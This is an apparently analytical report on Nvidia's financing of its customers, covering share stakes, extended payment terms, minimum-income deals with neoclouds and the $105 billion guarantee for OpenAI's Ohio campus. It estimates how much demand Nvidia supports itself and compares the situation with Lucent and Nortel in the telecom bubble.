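Sovereign and on-site enterprise sales would total about $80 billion in fiscal 2027, just under a fifth of Nvidia's revenue, if sovereign sales reach $63 billion and companies spend slightly more on on-site systems than they did in the year to July. Not all of this is independent demand, because the sovereign figure includes chips for tenants such as Microsoft. The budgets of a drugmaker or the South Korean government would probably survive a collapse in AI funding. But these buyers could not make up for a large cut by the hyperscalers, which are on course to spend about $220 billion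 with Nvidia that year.

Recent growth has also come mainly from other customers. Kress attributed most of ACIE's increase in the October quarter to Vera Rubin shipments to leading neoclouds and to AI labs that had started building their own data centers. She expected the main labs to provide about 15% of data center revenue in fiscal 2027 and about a quarter of Nvidia's business the following year. If both estimates are right, sales to the labs will grow much faster than Nvidia's total sales, and everyone else's share will shrink.

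Huang expects robots and factories to eventually increase the share of Nvidia's business that comes from outside the top hyperscalers. He told analysts in March that this share, then 40%, was "likely to grow" because industrial AI has to run where the work happens. He valued the industries involved at $50 trillion to $70 trillion, far more than those that deal only in information. But an industry's size is a poor guide to what it will spend on chips, and Nvidia's revenue from physical AI was just over $6 billion in fiscal 2026, about 3% of the total.

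He also said the turning point would come "in a few years", which is probably too late for a forecast that ends in December 2027. Suppose purchases for companies' own sites raised ACIE from 44% of data center revenue to half in fiscal 2028, while everything else kept its share. Based on Nvidia's guidance, those purchases would have to rise from about $15 billion a year to about $80 billion.

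## How Nvidia invests in, guarantees and rents from its customers

Nvidia buys shares in its customers, gives some of them longer to pay, rents computing from them, promises some neoclouds a minimum income and guarantees data center leases. Most of this support is new. Its holdings in other businesses rose from $40 billion in January 2026 to $99 billion in July. The maximum value of its guarantees rose from $3.5 billion in January to $118 billion in October, but $105 billion of that is for one campus in Ohio that won't open until 2028.

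The table gives the latest figure for each kind of support, mostly from the quarterly report Nvidia (2026) filed in August. Adding the amounts would be misleading because Nvidia has already spent some of this money and may never have to pay the rest.

| Support | Amount | What Nvidia gets | When Nvidia pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | $99 billion held, $25 billion more promised (July) | Part ownership | When it buys them |
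| Trade credit | $63 billion owed by customers (July) | Larger orders | It waits for its money, and loses it if a customer fails |
| Leases and cloud services | $102 billion (October) | Data centers and computing, some of them for others to use | Over up to 20 years, once service starts |
| Minimum payments to neoclouds | $36 billion (July) | Chip sales and a share of the rent | When no one else will pay more for the capacity |
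| Guarantees | Up to $118 billion (October) | Sites for its chips | If a partner defaults |

### Shares in labs, neoclouds and other companies

Nvidia spent $42.4 billion on other companies' shares in the first half of fiscal 2027, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier. That was more than half the cash its operations brought in, and slightly more than it paid to buy back its own stock. It planned to invest up to $18 billion more by the end of January 2027.

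Nvidia has invested the most in AI labs. Fortune (2026) put its investments in the leading labs at nearly $50 billion, of which $30 billion went to OpenAI. In November 2025 Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. In the same deal, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of computing on Nvidia chips from Microsoft's cloud. Some of Nvidia's money can therefore come back to it through Microsoft, though Anthropic can also spend it on salaries or on Google's chips.

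Nvidia's investments in neoclouds are smaller. It put $2 billion into CoreWeave in January 2026 and in March agreed to put the same amount into Nebius. At the rate of CoreWeave's capital spending in the September quarter, $2 billion would last less than two weeks. But a neocloud can borrow against new equity. If lenders cover 75% of the cost of chips, as they reportedly did for the ones CoreWeave rents to OpenAI, $2 billion of equity can buy $8 billion of chips.

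Some of the $99 billion is in companies other than customers, including Intel, the network equipment maker Nokia, and Synopsys, which makes software for designing chips. Another $3.3 billion is in "infrastructure financiers", companies that fund data centers. In the July quarter Nvidia also received warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a set price, in publicly traded companies it did not name. It valued the warrants at $824 million.

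About half of the portfolio is in public companies. Shares worth $12.3 billion moved from the private to the public holdings during the July quarter, most likely because of SpaceX's IPO, since Nvidia had invested in xAI before SpaceX absorbed it. Nvidia could not have sold most of its public shares quickly, because short-term restrictions covered $36.9 billion of them.

Gains on its shareholdings also added $23.7 billion to Nvidia's profit before tax in the first half of fiscal 2027, about a sixth of the total. Those gains would turn into losses if investors lost confidence in AI companies. If the portfolio lost half its value, Nvidia could afford the loss of about $50 billion, since it earned $59.7 billion in the July quarter alone. But its customers would probably be cutting orders at the same time.

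### How $100 billion for OpenAI became $30 billion

In September 2025 Nvidia signed a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI. It would pay in stages as OpenAI installed at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems, starting with Vera Rubin in the second half of 2026. If the stages were equal, Nvidia would invest $10 billion per gigawatt, about a quarter of what it could earn by selling a gigawatt of Vera Rubin systems.

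The letter was not binding, and Nvidia warned investors in November 2025 that it might never lead to a final agreement. In late January 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that the plan had stalled. Huang responded that the $100 billion had never been a commitment. A few weeks later Nvidia agreed to invest $30 billion in OpenAI's next funding round, alongside Amazon and SoftBank. In March Huang said that a $100 billion investment was probably no longer possible because OpenAI was preparing to go public.

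The $30 billion deal is simpler than the original plan because it does not depend on how many chips OpenAI installs. It also puts less of Nvidia's cash at risk. But Nvidia has since guaranteed up to $105 billion for OpenAI's Ohio campus, so it could now lose up to $135 billion on OpenAI, more than under the original plan.

### Longer payment terms

Tunguz pointed out that Nvidia's unpaid invoices had grown by 64% while its revenue had grown by 18%. According to him, Kress attributed the rise in unpaid invoices to "extended payment terms on large, multi-quarter agreements with certain investment-grade customers".

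Those two growth rates cover different periods. From January to July, receivables grew by 64% and quarterly revenue grew by 41%. If customers had paid as quickly in July as they did in January, they would have owed about $54 billion instead of $63 billion. Longer payment terms, together with any rush of shipments late in the quarter, added about $9 billion of credit.

Tunguz expects Nvidia to offer more financing of this kind as it sells more to companies with weaker finances than the hyperscalers. The current requirement of an investment-grade rating would exclude OpenAI and CoreWeave. Other customers pay Nvidia in advance. These payments totaled $15.6 billion in the first half of fiscal 2027, about twice as much as a year earlier.

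This is probably the safest of Nvidia's five kinds of support, since these customers are creditworthy and have to pay within a year.

### Nvidia as a tenant

Nvidia also rents cloud computing and data centers, some of them from companies that buy its chips. Its commitments for cloud services and for leases that had not yet begun grew from $74 billion in July 2026 to $102 billion in October. The July total had three parts:

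| Commitment | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud services | $29 billion | Research on Nvidia's own AI models and driving software |
| Data centers for its own use | $25 billion | Designing and testing chips, networks and systems |
| Data centers for others | $20 billion | Nvidia expects to pass these leases on to other companies |

Nvidia's commitments to rent cloud services grew fastest in 2025, when they rose from $12.6 billion to $26.0 billion in a single quarter, according to results commentary that Boardroom Alpha republished. Critics could see these contracts as circular, since a cloud company can use the rent Nvidia pays it to buy Nvidia's chips. In autumn 2025, for example, news outlets reported a deal for Nvidia to rent its own chips back from the neocloud Lambda for about $1.5 billion.

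But Nvidia does develop large AI models, and a company of its size could easily need the cloud computing it has committed to rent. About $8 billion of those commitments fall due in fiscal 2028, while Nvidia was spending on research and development at a rate of $28 billion a year in the July quarter.

The $20 billion of leases for others is a more direct form of support. A developer or its bank may refuse a 15-year lease with a young neocloud but accept one with Nvidia. Nvidia takes the lease, secures the building and power, and plans to hand both over to a customer that will fill the site with Nvidia chips. If it can't find a customer, it owes the rent itself, about $1.3 billion a year if spread evenly. The leases are due to start in fiscal 2028 and 2029, so Nvidia has some time to find tenants.

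### A minimum income for neoclouds

In the quarter to July 2026, Nvidia introduced a new kind of contract with a few neoclouds and committed $36 billion under it. The neocloud buys Nvidia's systems, and Nvidia promises to rent capacity from it, typically for six years. The neocloud can take the capacity back whenever another customer offers a better price. Nvidia's commitment shrinks as other customers use the capacity, and Nvidia gets a share of what they pay if the business does well enough.

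Nvidia had an earlier, similar agreement with CoreWeave. In September 2025 CoreWeave disclosed a $6.3 billion order that requires Nvidia to buy any of the covered capacity CoreWeave can't sell to others through April 2032.

Suppose a neocloud buys $1 billion of racks, and Nvidia promises to pay at least $150 million a year for the capacity and gets a tenth of any rent above that minimum. If an outside customer pays $250 million a year, Nvidia owes nothing and receives $10 million. If no one else wants the capacity, Nvidia has to pay the $150 million but can use the computers itself.

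In this example, Nvidia could earn $60 million from its share of the rent over six years, but it might have to pay $900 million. The rent alone would not justify that risk. Nvidia takes it to sell the racks, which would earn it about $750 million at its usual gross margin of 75%. Kress said that Nvidia gets paid twice, but the first payment, from the sale, is far more important than the second. If rents collapsed early in the contract, Nvidia could pay out more than it had earned on the sale.

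The promise is most valuable to lenders. As the five-year loan example showed, much of a neocloud's borrowing depends on what lenders think chips will earn after the first contract ends. A six-year minimum from Nvidia would cover the whole loan period. It would also expose Nvidia to losses at every neocloud at once, because a downturn would lower rents for its chips at all of them. Nvidia could have to pay up to $6 billion in fiscal 2028, and most of the rest later.

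### Guarantees for neoclouds

Nvidia first guaranteed leases on a much smaller scale than in Ohio. In its annual report for fiscal 2026, it disclosed about $3.5 billion of guarantees for selected neoclouds' data centers. They cover the site, its electricity and a building without computers, which the industry calls "land, power and shell". If a neocloud stops paying rent, Nvidia has to pay the landlord.

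These agreements run for five to seven years, and Nvidia's exposure falls with each payment the neocloud makes. The neoclouds have put $712 million into escrow to cover part of any loss. In return for taking on the rest of the risk, Nvidia gets a finished building where a customer can install its chips.

The most Nvidia could have to pay under all its guarantees rose by $9.5 billion in a quarter to $118 billion in October, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia's AI Financing Guarantees Hit $118 Billion* (2026). Ohio still accounted for $105 billion of that, so the maximum for the other guarantees had risen from $3.5 billion to about $13 billion. Nvidia had made no payments under any of its guarantees by 25 October, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026). EconoTimes had also reported that Nvidia was considering billions of dollars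 of credit support for a data center that Nscale plans for Anthropic.

Nvidia could issue more guarantees under the $500 billion financing plan of August 2026. The investment firms behind the plan are supposed to provide the money and judge the risks themselves, but Nvidia may guarantee part of some projects' value, though the preliminary agreements do not require it to.

### OpenAI's campus in Ohio

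Nvidia's largest guarantee is for the PORTS-Pike Technology Campus in Pike County, southern Ohio, on and around the site of a closed uranium enrichment plant. SB Energy, an energy and data center developer controlled by SoftBank, will build, own and operate the campus. OpenAI has signed a 20-year lease.

At full size, the campus would supply its computers with 8 gigawatts, not counting power for cooling and other overhead. Nvidia's guarantee covers the first 4.25 gigawatts, in nine data centers. OpenAI expects the first 800 megawatts in 2028, largely from existing power infrastructure. The rest requires new power plants, including gas-fired ones, and new transmission lines, so delays are a serious risk.

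Nvidia (2026) announced on 17 August that it is investing $1.5 billion in SB Energy, joining SoftBank and OpenAI as a shareholder. OpenAI will therefore rent from a company it partly owns. Nvidia has a stake in both companies and guarantees what OpenAI owes SB Energy.

Without the guarantee, SB Energy's lenders would depend on OpenAI, which has no investment-grade credit rating, to pay rent for 20 years. In the published form of the contract, the landlord agreed to the lease "if and only if" Nvidia signed the guarantee. Nvidia's support almost certainly made the deal for this campus possible, though OpenAI might have rented elsewhere without it.

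In return, Nvidia gets a site that has to use its equipment for at least 20 years, with limited exceptions. In *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence*, a blog post about the deal, Nvidia estimated that filling the first 4.25 gigawatts would take about 1.5 million GPUs and bring in $150 billion to $200 billion of revenue. OpenAI could then replace the chips with each new generation. At Nvidia's usual gross margin, the first set alone would bring in at least $112 billion of gross profit, more than the most Nvidia could owe under the guarantee.

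Nvidia's guarantee is a form of vendor financing, because its credit is helping a customer get a building that can hold only Nvidia's chips. Nvidia denies in its post that the arrangement is circular financing, arguing that "OpenAI will pay the lease". That is true as long as OpenAI can pay, but Nvidia gave the guarantee because lenders were not willing to rely on OpenAI's ability to do so.

### From $250 billion to $105 billion

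The guarantee Nvidia signed was less than half the size of the one first reported. In July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported talks about $250 billion of support for the lease and construction debt. Constantin noted that the companies were also discussing up to $350 billion of financing for the chips.

Patrizio (2026) suggested in *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center* that the reduction might show a lack of confidence in OpenAI. Alan Howard, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told him that Nvidia had been "sticking their neck out a bit too far" and that the risk had made investors very nervous.

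Most of the $145 billion reduction came from covering only part of the campus. Spread evenly over 8 gigawatts, a $250 billion guarantee would have included about $133 billion for the first 4.25 gigawatts. Limiting the guarantee to those 4.25 gigawatts therefore accounts for about $117 billion of the reduction, and narrower terms or lower estimates account for the other $28 billion or so. Nvidia also has an option to support the remaining 3.75 gigawatts. At the reduced guarantee's rate per gigawatt, that would add about $93 billion and bring the total to nearly $200 billion.

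The smaller guarantee shows that Nvidia wants to see how the first part goes before deciding on the second. This is a sensible precaution with any tenant and does not show that Nvidia has lost confidence in OpenAI.

### What happens if OpenAI defaults

*Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI* (Dina, 2026) compares Nvidia's residual value guarantee to the one behind a car lease. Such a guarantee is a promise that something will still be worth a set amount if the person renting it stops paying. SB Energy would first have to look for another tenant or a buyer, and Nvidia would cover only the remaining shortfall.

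Nvidia's guarantee covers some of OpenAI's rent and some of the buildings' value, but not everything OpenAI owes. Nvidia's quarterly report describes the guarantee as covering "defined portions of lease and power payments", and the contract can require Nvidia to pay some of the project's running costs after a default. Dina's conclusion that Nvidia is not backing OpenAI's rent therefore goes too far.

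The contract sets out a sequence of events before Nvidia has to pay for a loss:

1. A data center has to be ready for service under the terms of the lease. Until then, SB Energy and its lenders bear most of the risk of construction.
2. OpenAI has to become insolvent, or fail to pay and use up the time allowed for putting that right. Nvidia may pay on OpenAI's behalf at this stage to keep the lease alive, but it does not have to.
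3. If SB Energy has the right to end the lease and intends to do so, it notifies Nvidia. Nvidia has a set period to check the claim, and pays certain costs in the meantime.
4. Nvidia chooses what happens next.

It has five choices at that point:

| Nvidia's choice | What happens | What Nvidia pays |
|---|---|---|
| Take over the lease | Nvidia, or a company it names, becomes the tenant | The tenant's obligations from then on |
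| Find a new tenant | SB Energy tries to rent out the site again | Any loss that remains |
| Sell | SB Energy puts the site on the market | Any loss that remains |
| Let the lease end | SB Energy keeps the site without a tenant | The loss under the contract's formula |
| Wait for up to a year | Nvidia puts off the decision | Running costs during the wait |

Nvidia has redacted the formula for the loss and the detailed terms of most of these choices. As a simplified example, suppose all nine data centers are open, the guaranteed value is still close to $105 billion, and OpenAI fails. If SB Energy could sell the site for $65 billion, Nvidia would owe about $40 billion, or roughly two months of its profit at the July quarter's rate.

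SB Energy also has to try to collect from OpenAI's parent company and from insurance, and whatever it recovers reduces what Nvidia owes. Dina reports that OpenAI has agreed to repay anything Nvidia pays out. That promise would be worth most if OpenAI had missed a payment because it was temporarily short of cash, and less if OpenAI were insolvent, because Nvidia would then be one of many creditors.

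Nvidia would lose least if a rival had taken OpenAI's customers and wanted the campus, and most if demand for AI had fallen everywhere, when its own sales would also be weakest. The requirement to use Nvidia's equipment would put off any buyer, such as Google, that preferred other chips.

The guarantee ends after 20 years, or earlier if OpenAI earns a good enough credit rating or provides a guarantee from a highly rated bank. Nvidia's exposure also declines as OpenAI pays its rent. Nvidia may therefore be released within a few years if OpenAI prospers, but it stays responsible if OpenAI struggles.

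None of this covers the chips, which would cost far more than $105 billion. But the contract includes detailed rules for any Nvidia-owned equipment at the site, such as a right to enter the buildings, repossess the equipment and sell it. Fortune describes the campus as hosting Nvidia computing "leased to OpenAI". Nvidia may therefore be leaving itself the option to own some of the chips and rent them to OpenAI, which would put more of its money at risk than the guarantee suggests. The rules could also be a precaution that Nvidia never needs.

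### Kress's conditions in November 2026

When Nvidia reported its October results, Kress said the company would owe money only if a partner defaulted and the contract's other conditions applied, according to International Business Times. The $118 billion was the most it could owe under all the agreements together. EconoTimes reported that the support would take effect gradually, as partners built their projects. Kress also said that Nvidia would remain selective about further deals.

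These conditions clarified the existing terms. Nvidia's August filing had already disclosed that the Ohio guarantee depended on a default by OpenAI, that each part would generally start only when the lease for its data center began, and that the first part was due to start in fiscal 2029. The contract published with the filing required the building to be ready for service. Only the higher ceiling and the confirmation that Nvidia had paid nothing were new in November.

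No lease in Ohio had begun, so at most about $13 billion of the guarantees in the headline figure could have been in force in October. Nvidia had made no payments, but that is weak evidence that the guarantees are safe, because most of the agreements it might have to pay under had not yet started.

The conditions mainly protect Nvidia from having to pay for a site that is late or that SB Energy never finishes. They don't limit how much Nvidia would lose if OpenAI failed after the campus opened. The terms of the $9.5 billion added since August should become clearer when Nvidia files its delayed quarterly report.

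For Huang's forecast, the Ohio guarantee's dates matter more than its ceiling. The guarantee begins after 2027, as will most or all of the chip sales it is meant to secure. Nvidia's support could instead affect the forecast through the money it has already invested in labs and neoclouds, and through the minimum payments and smaller guarantees that help neoclouds borrow for chips they will install in 2027.

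## How much of the demand Nvidia pays for itself

One way to assess the charge of circular financing is to estimate how much revenue Nvidia would lose if it stopped supporting its customers. For fiscal 2028, which covers most of the last year of Huang's forecast, the sales at risk are probably between 8% and 22% of the total. The low figure counts only the cash Nvidia invests. The high figure adds the chips that customers could buy because Nvidia guarantees their rent or promises them a minimum income.

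Nvidia does not publish how much of the demand for its products it pays for itself. The closest it has come was to state in its August 2026 quarterly report that "one AI research and deployment company" contributed a meaningful amount of revenue by renting from Nvidia's customers. Nvidia did not give the amount. The company is almost certainly OpenAI, which describes itself in those words.

### Why one big total misleads

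Some commentators have added up everything Nvidia has promised or invested. *NVIDIA's $108b Quarter* (Tunguz, 2026) gave a total of $581 billion in August. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) put commitments to suppliers and customers at $540 billion in November. Nearly half of the first total and almost three-quarters of the second is money Nvidia has promised its suppliers, mainly for memory and manufacturing. That money doesn't help customers pay for chips, though the commitments would matter a great deal if demand fell.

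The remainder still combines cash Nvidia has already spent on shares with guarantees that may never cost it anything. Much of the $102 billion for leases and cloud services pays for Nvidia's own research.

The amounts can also overlap. Nvidia might own shares in a neocloud, guarantee the rent on its building and promise a minimum income from the chips inside, and all three would help to pay for the same racks. *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals* (Tunguz, 2026) counted $32 billion of promises to neoclouds as part of the $102 billion. These October figures are probably separate, because the equivalent total in July, $74 billion, did not include the $36 billion then promised to neoclouds.

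### The low estimate: cash invested

Nvidia spent $58.1 billion on other companies' shares in the first nine months of fiscal 2027, nearly 12 times as much as a year earlier, according to Osmonbekov's *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies' stock in 9 months* (2026). The table compares its investments with its sales, in billions of dollars. The investment figure for all of fiscal 2026 covers only private companies and infrastructure funds.

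| Period | Cash invested | Revenue | Investment as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| First nine months of fiscal 2026 | 4.95 | 147.8 | 3% |
| All of fiscal 2026 | 17.5 | 215.9 | 8% |
| First nine months of fiscal 2027 | 58.1 | 293.6 | 20% |

Nvidia's investments have grown much faster than its sales since September 2025, when Fortune reasonably judged that such deals drove a relatively small part of its revenue. The 20% share will probably fall by the end of the year. In July Nvidia planned to invest up to $18 billion more by January, and it had spent $15.7 billion by late October. If it adds only a few billion more, the share for fiscal 2027 will be about 14%.

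If Nvidia invests another $60 billion in fiscal 2028, that would equal 8% of the $741 billion of revenue it expects that year. The $60 billion is a high assumption, since as of July Nvidia had committed to only $3 billion of investments for that year.

Counting each dollar Nvidia invests as a dollar of sales gives only a rough estimate. A lab that spent Nvidia's money renting capacity from Oracle would pay about $65 billion per gigawatt over five years. Oracle would spend $40 billion of that on Vera Rubin systems, so at most about 60 cents of each dollar would reach Nvidia. Some of the money also goes to companies that aren't customers, and Kress said in November that Nvidia wanted to help suppliers that need capital to expand. For neoclouds, the estimate understates sales, because they can borrow against new shares and buy chips worth several times Nvidia's investment.

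### The high estimate: guarantees and minimum payments

In October, Nvidia's promises of minimum income to neoclouds totaled $32 billion. Spread evenly over six years, that is about $5.3 billion a year, enough to repay a $25 billion loan at 8%. If the loan covered three-quarters of the cost of the chips, the neoclouds could buy about $33 billion worth. They would also have to pay for power and staff, so this estimate is on the high side.

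Estimating the sales supported by Nvidia's guarantees takes another step, because they cover buildings instead of chips. The Ohio guarantee works out to about $1.2 billion a year for each gigawatt. Nvidia's other guarantees total about $13 billion, and the older ones run for five to seven years. If all of them ran for six, they would cover rent of $2.2 billion a year, or about 1.75 gigawatts at the Ohio rate. Filling those buildings with Vera Rubin systems would bring Nvidia about $70 billion. If the newest guarantees last longer than six years, they cover fewer buildings and the $70 billion estimate is too high.

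| Fiscal 2028, billions of dollars | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Cash invested | 60 | 60 |
| Chips bought with the help of minimum payments | – | 33 |
| Chips for buildings with guaranteed rent | – | 70 |
| **Total** | **60** | **163** |
| **Share of expected revenue** | **8%** | **22%** |

The high estimate assumes that customers buy all of these chips in a single year and that none of the support overlaps. Because the Ohio campus won't open until 2028, the estimate leaves out its first $150 billion to $200 billion of chips, which would roughly double the total. It also leaves out the $20 billion of leases that Nvidia plans to pass on to other companies, because Nvidia expects to pay almost nothing on them before fiscal 2029.

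investingLive (2025) reported an estimate from Goldman Sachs that falls between the two. The bank expected "circular revenue" from start-ups in which Nvidia holds shares to make up less than 15% of Nvidia's 2027 revenue. It was writing in October 2025, when Nvidia still planned to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI but had not yet agreed to most of its guarantees.

About $150 billion of the high estimate would fall within the eleven months of fiscal 2028 that count toward Huang's forecast. Nvidia's guidance exceeds $1 trillion by almost exactly that amount, so the company could lose every supported sale in the high estimate and still come close to the forecast, provided its other customers kept buying.

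### Which sales would disappear

Nvidia would not lose all of these sales if it withdrew its support. For example, if it helps a lab fill a one-gigawatt data center with $40 billion of Nvidia systems, the sales it would lose by withdrawing depend on what the lab would do without that help.

| Without Nvidia's help, the lab would have | Nvidia's sales to the lab | Total spending on AI chips |
|---|---|---|
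| Bought the same systems with a costlier loan | No change | No change |
| Bought a rival's chips | $40 billion lower | About the same |
| Built nothing | $40 billion lower | $40 billion lower |

The critics worry mainly about a lab that would have built nothing without Nvidia's support, because the support then makes AI demand look larger than it is. If the lab would have bought a rival's chips instead, the support works more like a discount. The demand is real, and Nvidia keeps a sale it would have lost.

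Nvidia's support seems both to create sales that would not otherwise happen and to keep customers from choosing rivals. In a filing, the company says it expects its promises to neoclouds to lead to "incremental" installations of its equipment. It also says that neoclouds and labs have plenty of demand but can't get investment-grade financing. But the Ohio guarantee also secures exclusivity, and OpenAI has other suppliers to choose from. dcahn's *Circular Deals & Supply Chain Dynamics* notes that AMD agreed to supply 6 gigawatts to OpenAI and offered it rights to as much as 10% of AMD's shares. Soon afterward, Broadcom agreed to build another 10 gigawatts with OpenAI.

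dcahn thought such deals were inevitable. The hyperscalers used to carry all the risk that demand would disappoint, and the neoclouds were too small to take it over, so the chip companies had to bear some of it. If that is right, Nvidia can't easily withdraw. A rival would offer the same help.

The October quarter is a weak test of what happens when Nvidia becomes stricter, because its support for customers did not clearly shrink. Kress said the company would be "disciplined" and "selective" in its support, and its promises to neoclouds fell by $4 billion. But those promises fall automatically when outside customers take up the capacity, and Nvidia added $9.5 billion of guarantees. Tunguz warned that squeezing neoclouds would make Nvidia more dependent on the hyperscalers, which are designing their own chips. He pointed out that the share of data center revenue from customers other than hyperscalers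 had slipped from 45% to 44%. Those customers' spending still rose by 18% in the quarter.

Nvidia could also sell the chips to other customers. In August Huang described nearly $120 billion of demand beyond what the company expected to supply. That would replace most of the $163 billion, but only if those customers don't need the same support.

### The comparison with Lucent and Nortel

The US Telecommunications Act of 1996 opened local telephone markets to competition, and hundreds of new companies, most with little revenue, set out to build networks. Lucent, which had been AT&T's equipment business, and its Canadian rival Nortel lent some of them money to buy switches and fiber-optic gear. In 1998, for example, Lucent agreed to lend up to $2 billion to Winstar, a company that connected office buildings through radio antennas on their roofs. Winstar went bankrupt in April 2001, owing Lucent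 roughly $700 million.

The table leaves out businesses that Lucent later spun off. Nvidia's column counts its guarantees and its promises to neoclouds, but not its shares.

| | Lucent | Nortel | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support promised | $8.1 billion (2000) | About $3 billion (around 2000) | $150 billion (October 2026) |
| Share of a year's revenue | 28% | About 10% | 41% |
| Main form | Loans and loan guarantees | Loans | Lease guarantees and minimum payments |
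| Typical customer | New telephone companies | New telephone and mobile companies | AI labs and neoclouds |
| Money set aside for bad debts | More than $3 billion, fiscal 2001–2002 | Roughly $1 billion, 2001 | No guarantee payments so far |
| Revenue at the peak | $28.9 billion, fiscal 2000 | About $30 billion, 2000 | – |
| Revenue after the crash | $8.5 billion, fiscal 2003 | Under $11 billion, 2002 | – |

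Nvidia has promised more support relative to its sales than Lucent had. Ohio accounts for most of Nvidia's support, which would otherwise be about 12% of sales. But Lucent's $8.1 billion was also a maximum, much of which customers had not yet borrowed.

Like OpenAI and CoreWeave, Winstar was growing quickly and losing money, and it needed investors to keep funding it. In both periods, suppliers also competed to finance the same customer. Lucent, Nortel and Ericsson all lent to the mobile company Leap Wireless, which went bankrupt in 2003.

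Lucent's yearly revenue fell by about $20 billion, several times what it wrote off on bad loans to customers. Customers that had borrowed from banks and bond investors also stopped buying, as did established telephone companies that had never needed Lucent's credit. The 22% in the high estimate covers only the sales that depend directly on Nvidia's help, so Nvidia could lose more than that in a general downturn.

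Nvidia is much better able to survive losses on its support than Lucent was. Lucent's operations produced hardly any cash in the two years before its crash, while Nvidia's produced $74.4 billion in the first half of fiscal 2027 alone. At the October quarter's rate, Nvidia would earn enough profit to cover all $118 billion of its guarantees in less than six months.

Nvidia has not been saving that money, however. In the same half-year it spent $88.5 billion on other companies' shares, its own shares and dividends, more than its operations brought in. It also sold $25 billion of bonds in June, roughly quadrupling its debt. Nvidia could save a great deal by ending its buybacks, which came to $61.2 billion over nine months.

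Nvidia also gets paid differently from Lucent. When Lucent lent a customer the money to buy its equipment, it recorded a sale before it had the cash. Nvidia usually collects within weeks or months, and its guarantees cover buildings. The difference would narrow if Nvidia began to finance the chips themselves, which Constantin reported in July as an option for Ohio.

The time Nvidia's customers took to pay rose to 60 days in July, which Tunguz saw as a possible warning sign. He put the figure at 43 to 46 days for the previous eight quarters, but Nvidia's *Q4FY26 CFO Commentary* gives more than 50 days for two of them, so the rise was less unusual than he suggested.

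Nvidia's customers are also using what they buy. After the telecom crash, most of the long-distance fiber in the United States lay unused, whereas in 2026 rents rose even for six-year-old Nvidia chips. This is the best argument against the comparison with telecom, although chips can be in use without being profitable. Telephone companies charged their customers for using the networks and still went bankrupt, and OpenAI spends about twice what it earns.

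Nvidia's shares in its customers add a risk that lending alone does not. James Kisner, an analyst at Water Tower Research, told Osmonbekov that the shares left Nvidia "double exposed" to a slowdown. Nvidia's gains on shares had already fallen from $7.8 billion in the July quarter to $1.8 billion in the October quarter.

### How accounting rules treat these sales

US accounting rules allow a company to count a sale in full even if it owns shares in the customer, as long as the customer will probably pay and the share purchase is a fair deal in its own right. If the seller overpays for the shares, the excess counts as a discount on the goods. If Nvidia sold a neocloud $4 billion of chips and, as part of the same deal, paid $2 billion for shares worth $1.5 billion, it could record only $3.5 billion of revenue. The same applies if Nvidia overpays to rent computing from a customer.

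The fair price of a private company's shares is partly a matter of judgment. Nvidia bought into OpenAI alongside Amazon and SoftBank, which suggests it did not pay a special price. Shares in CoreWeave and Nebius trade publicly, so they have a daily market price.

If Nvidia controlled a customer, it would have to combine the two companies' accounts, and sales between them would no longer count as revenue. Its stakes in the large labs are far too small to give it control. Control is less clear for some of the "infrastructure financiers" in which it had invested $3.3 billion by July. Nvidia concluded that it did not control them, so any chips they buy count as ordinary sales. It estimated that it could lose at most $4.7 billion on these financiers, which is small enough that a different conclusion would probably change little.

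Guarantees hardly appear in the accounts until a default becomes likely. Nvidia treats its guarantees for neoclouds as credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether someone fails to pay. It records changes in their value outside revenue and operating costs, and in July it considered their value insignificant. Its gross margin of about 75% therefore includes the profit on chips that the guarantees helped to sell, but not the risk Nvidia took on. Nvidia signed the Ohio guarantee after the July quarter ended, so the delayed quarterly report should be the first to show in detail how Nvidia accounts for it.

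Lucent and Nortel both had problems with their accounts as well as their lending. In 2004 the SEC charged Lucent with improperly recording about $1.1 billion of revenue in fiscal 2000, partly because staff had made side promises to customers that the accounts did not reflect. Lucent settled and paid $25 million. Nortel paid $35 million in 2007 to settle accounting fraud charges.

The SEC's reported inquiry into Nvidia is too preliminary to support a similar accusation. Competition authorities are asking more specific questions. Nvidia says that regulators in the US, Britain, China, South Korea and the EU have asked about its investments in AI developers and its contracts with customers. They are presumably concerned that Nvidia could use its money and scarce chips to keep rivals out, which is different from inflating revenue.

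Nvidia has faced a dispute over the source of its demand before. Investors allege that in 2017 and 2018 it misled them about how many of its gaming chips went to cryptocurrency miners, whose purchases then collapsed. Nvidia paid the SEC $5.5 million in 2022 to settle charges of inadequate disclosure, and in March 2026 a federal court in California allowed the investors to sue as a group. The sales to miners were real, and the dispute is over whether Nvidia disclosed how much of its growth depended on them.

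## What a shortfall would take and how it would spread

If Nvidia meets its guidance for the January quarter, it will have to sell about $450 billion of Blackwell and Rubin products between February and December 2027 to reach $1 trillion. Its guidance for fiscal 2028 implies about $595 billion in those months. Sales could run 24% below the guided level all year before Nvidia missed Huang's forecast. A shortfall of that size would reduce data center revenue for fiscal 2028 from $701 billion to about $530 billion.

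The table assumes that any shortfall is spread evenly over the year and that Edge Computing still brings in $40 billion. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

| Revenue growth in fiscal 2028 | Total revenue | Data center revenue | Blackwell and Rubin sales, 2025–2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% (guidance) | 741 | 701 | 1,145 |
| 60% | 678 | 638 | 1,090 |
| 50% | 635 | 595 | 1,055 |
| 35% | 572 | 532 | 1,000 |
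| 20% | 508 | 468 | 945 |
| None | 424 | 384 | 875 |

With 50% growth, Nvidia would miss its guidance by more than $100 billion, and its shares would probably fall sharply, but it would beat the March forecast by about $55 billion. Growth of 35% would be just enough to meet the forecast. The year's revenue would then be about what analysts expected before Nvidia gave its first guidance in August.

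Nvidia could also meet its guidance but miss the forecast, though this is less likely. About $145 billion of sales would have to move to products that Huang excluded, such as Rubin Ultra, or slip into January 2028.

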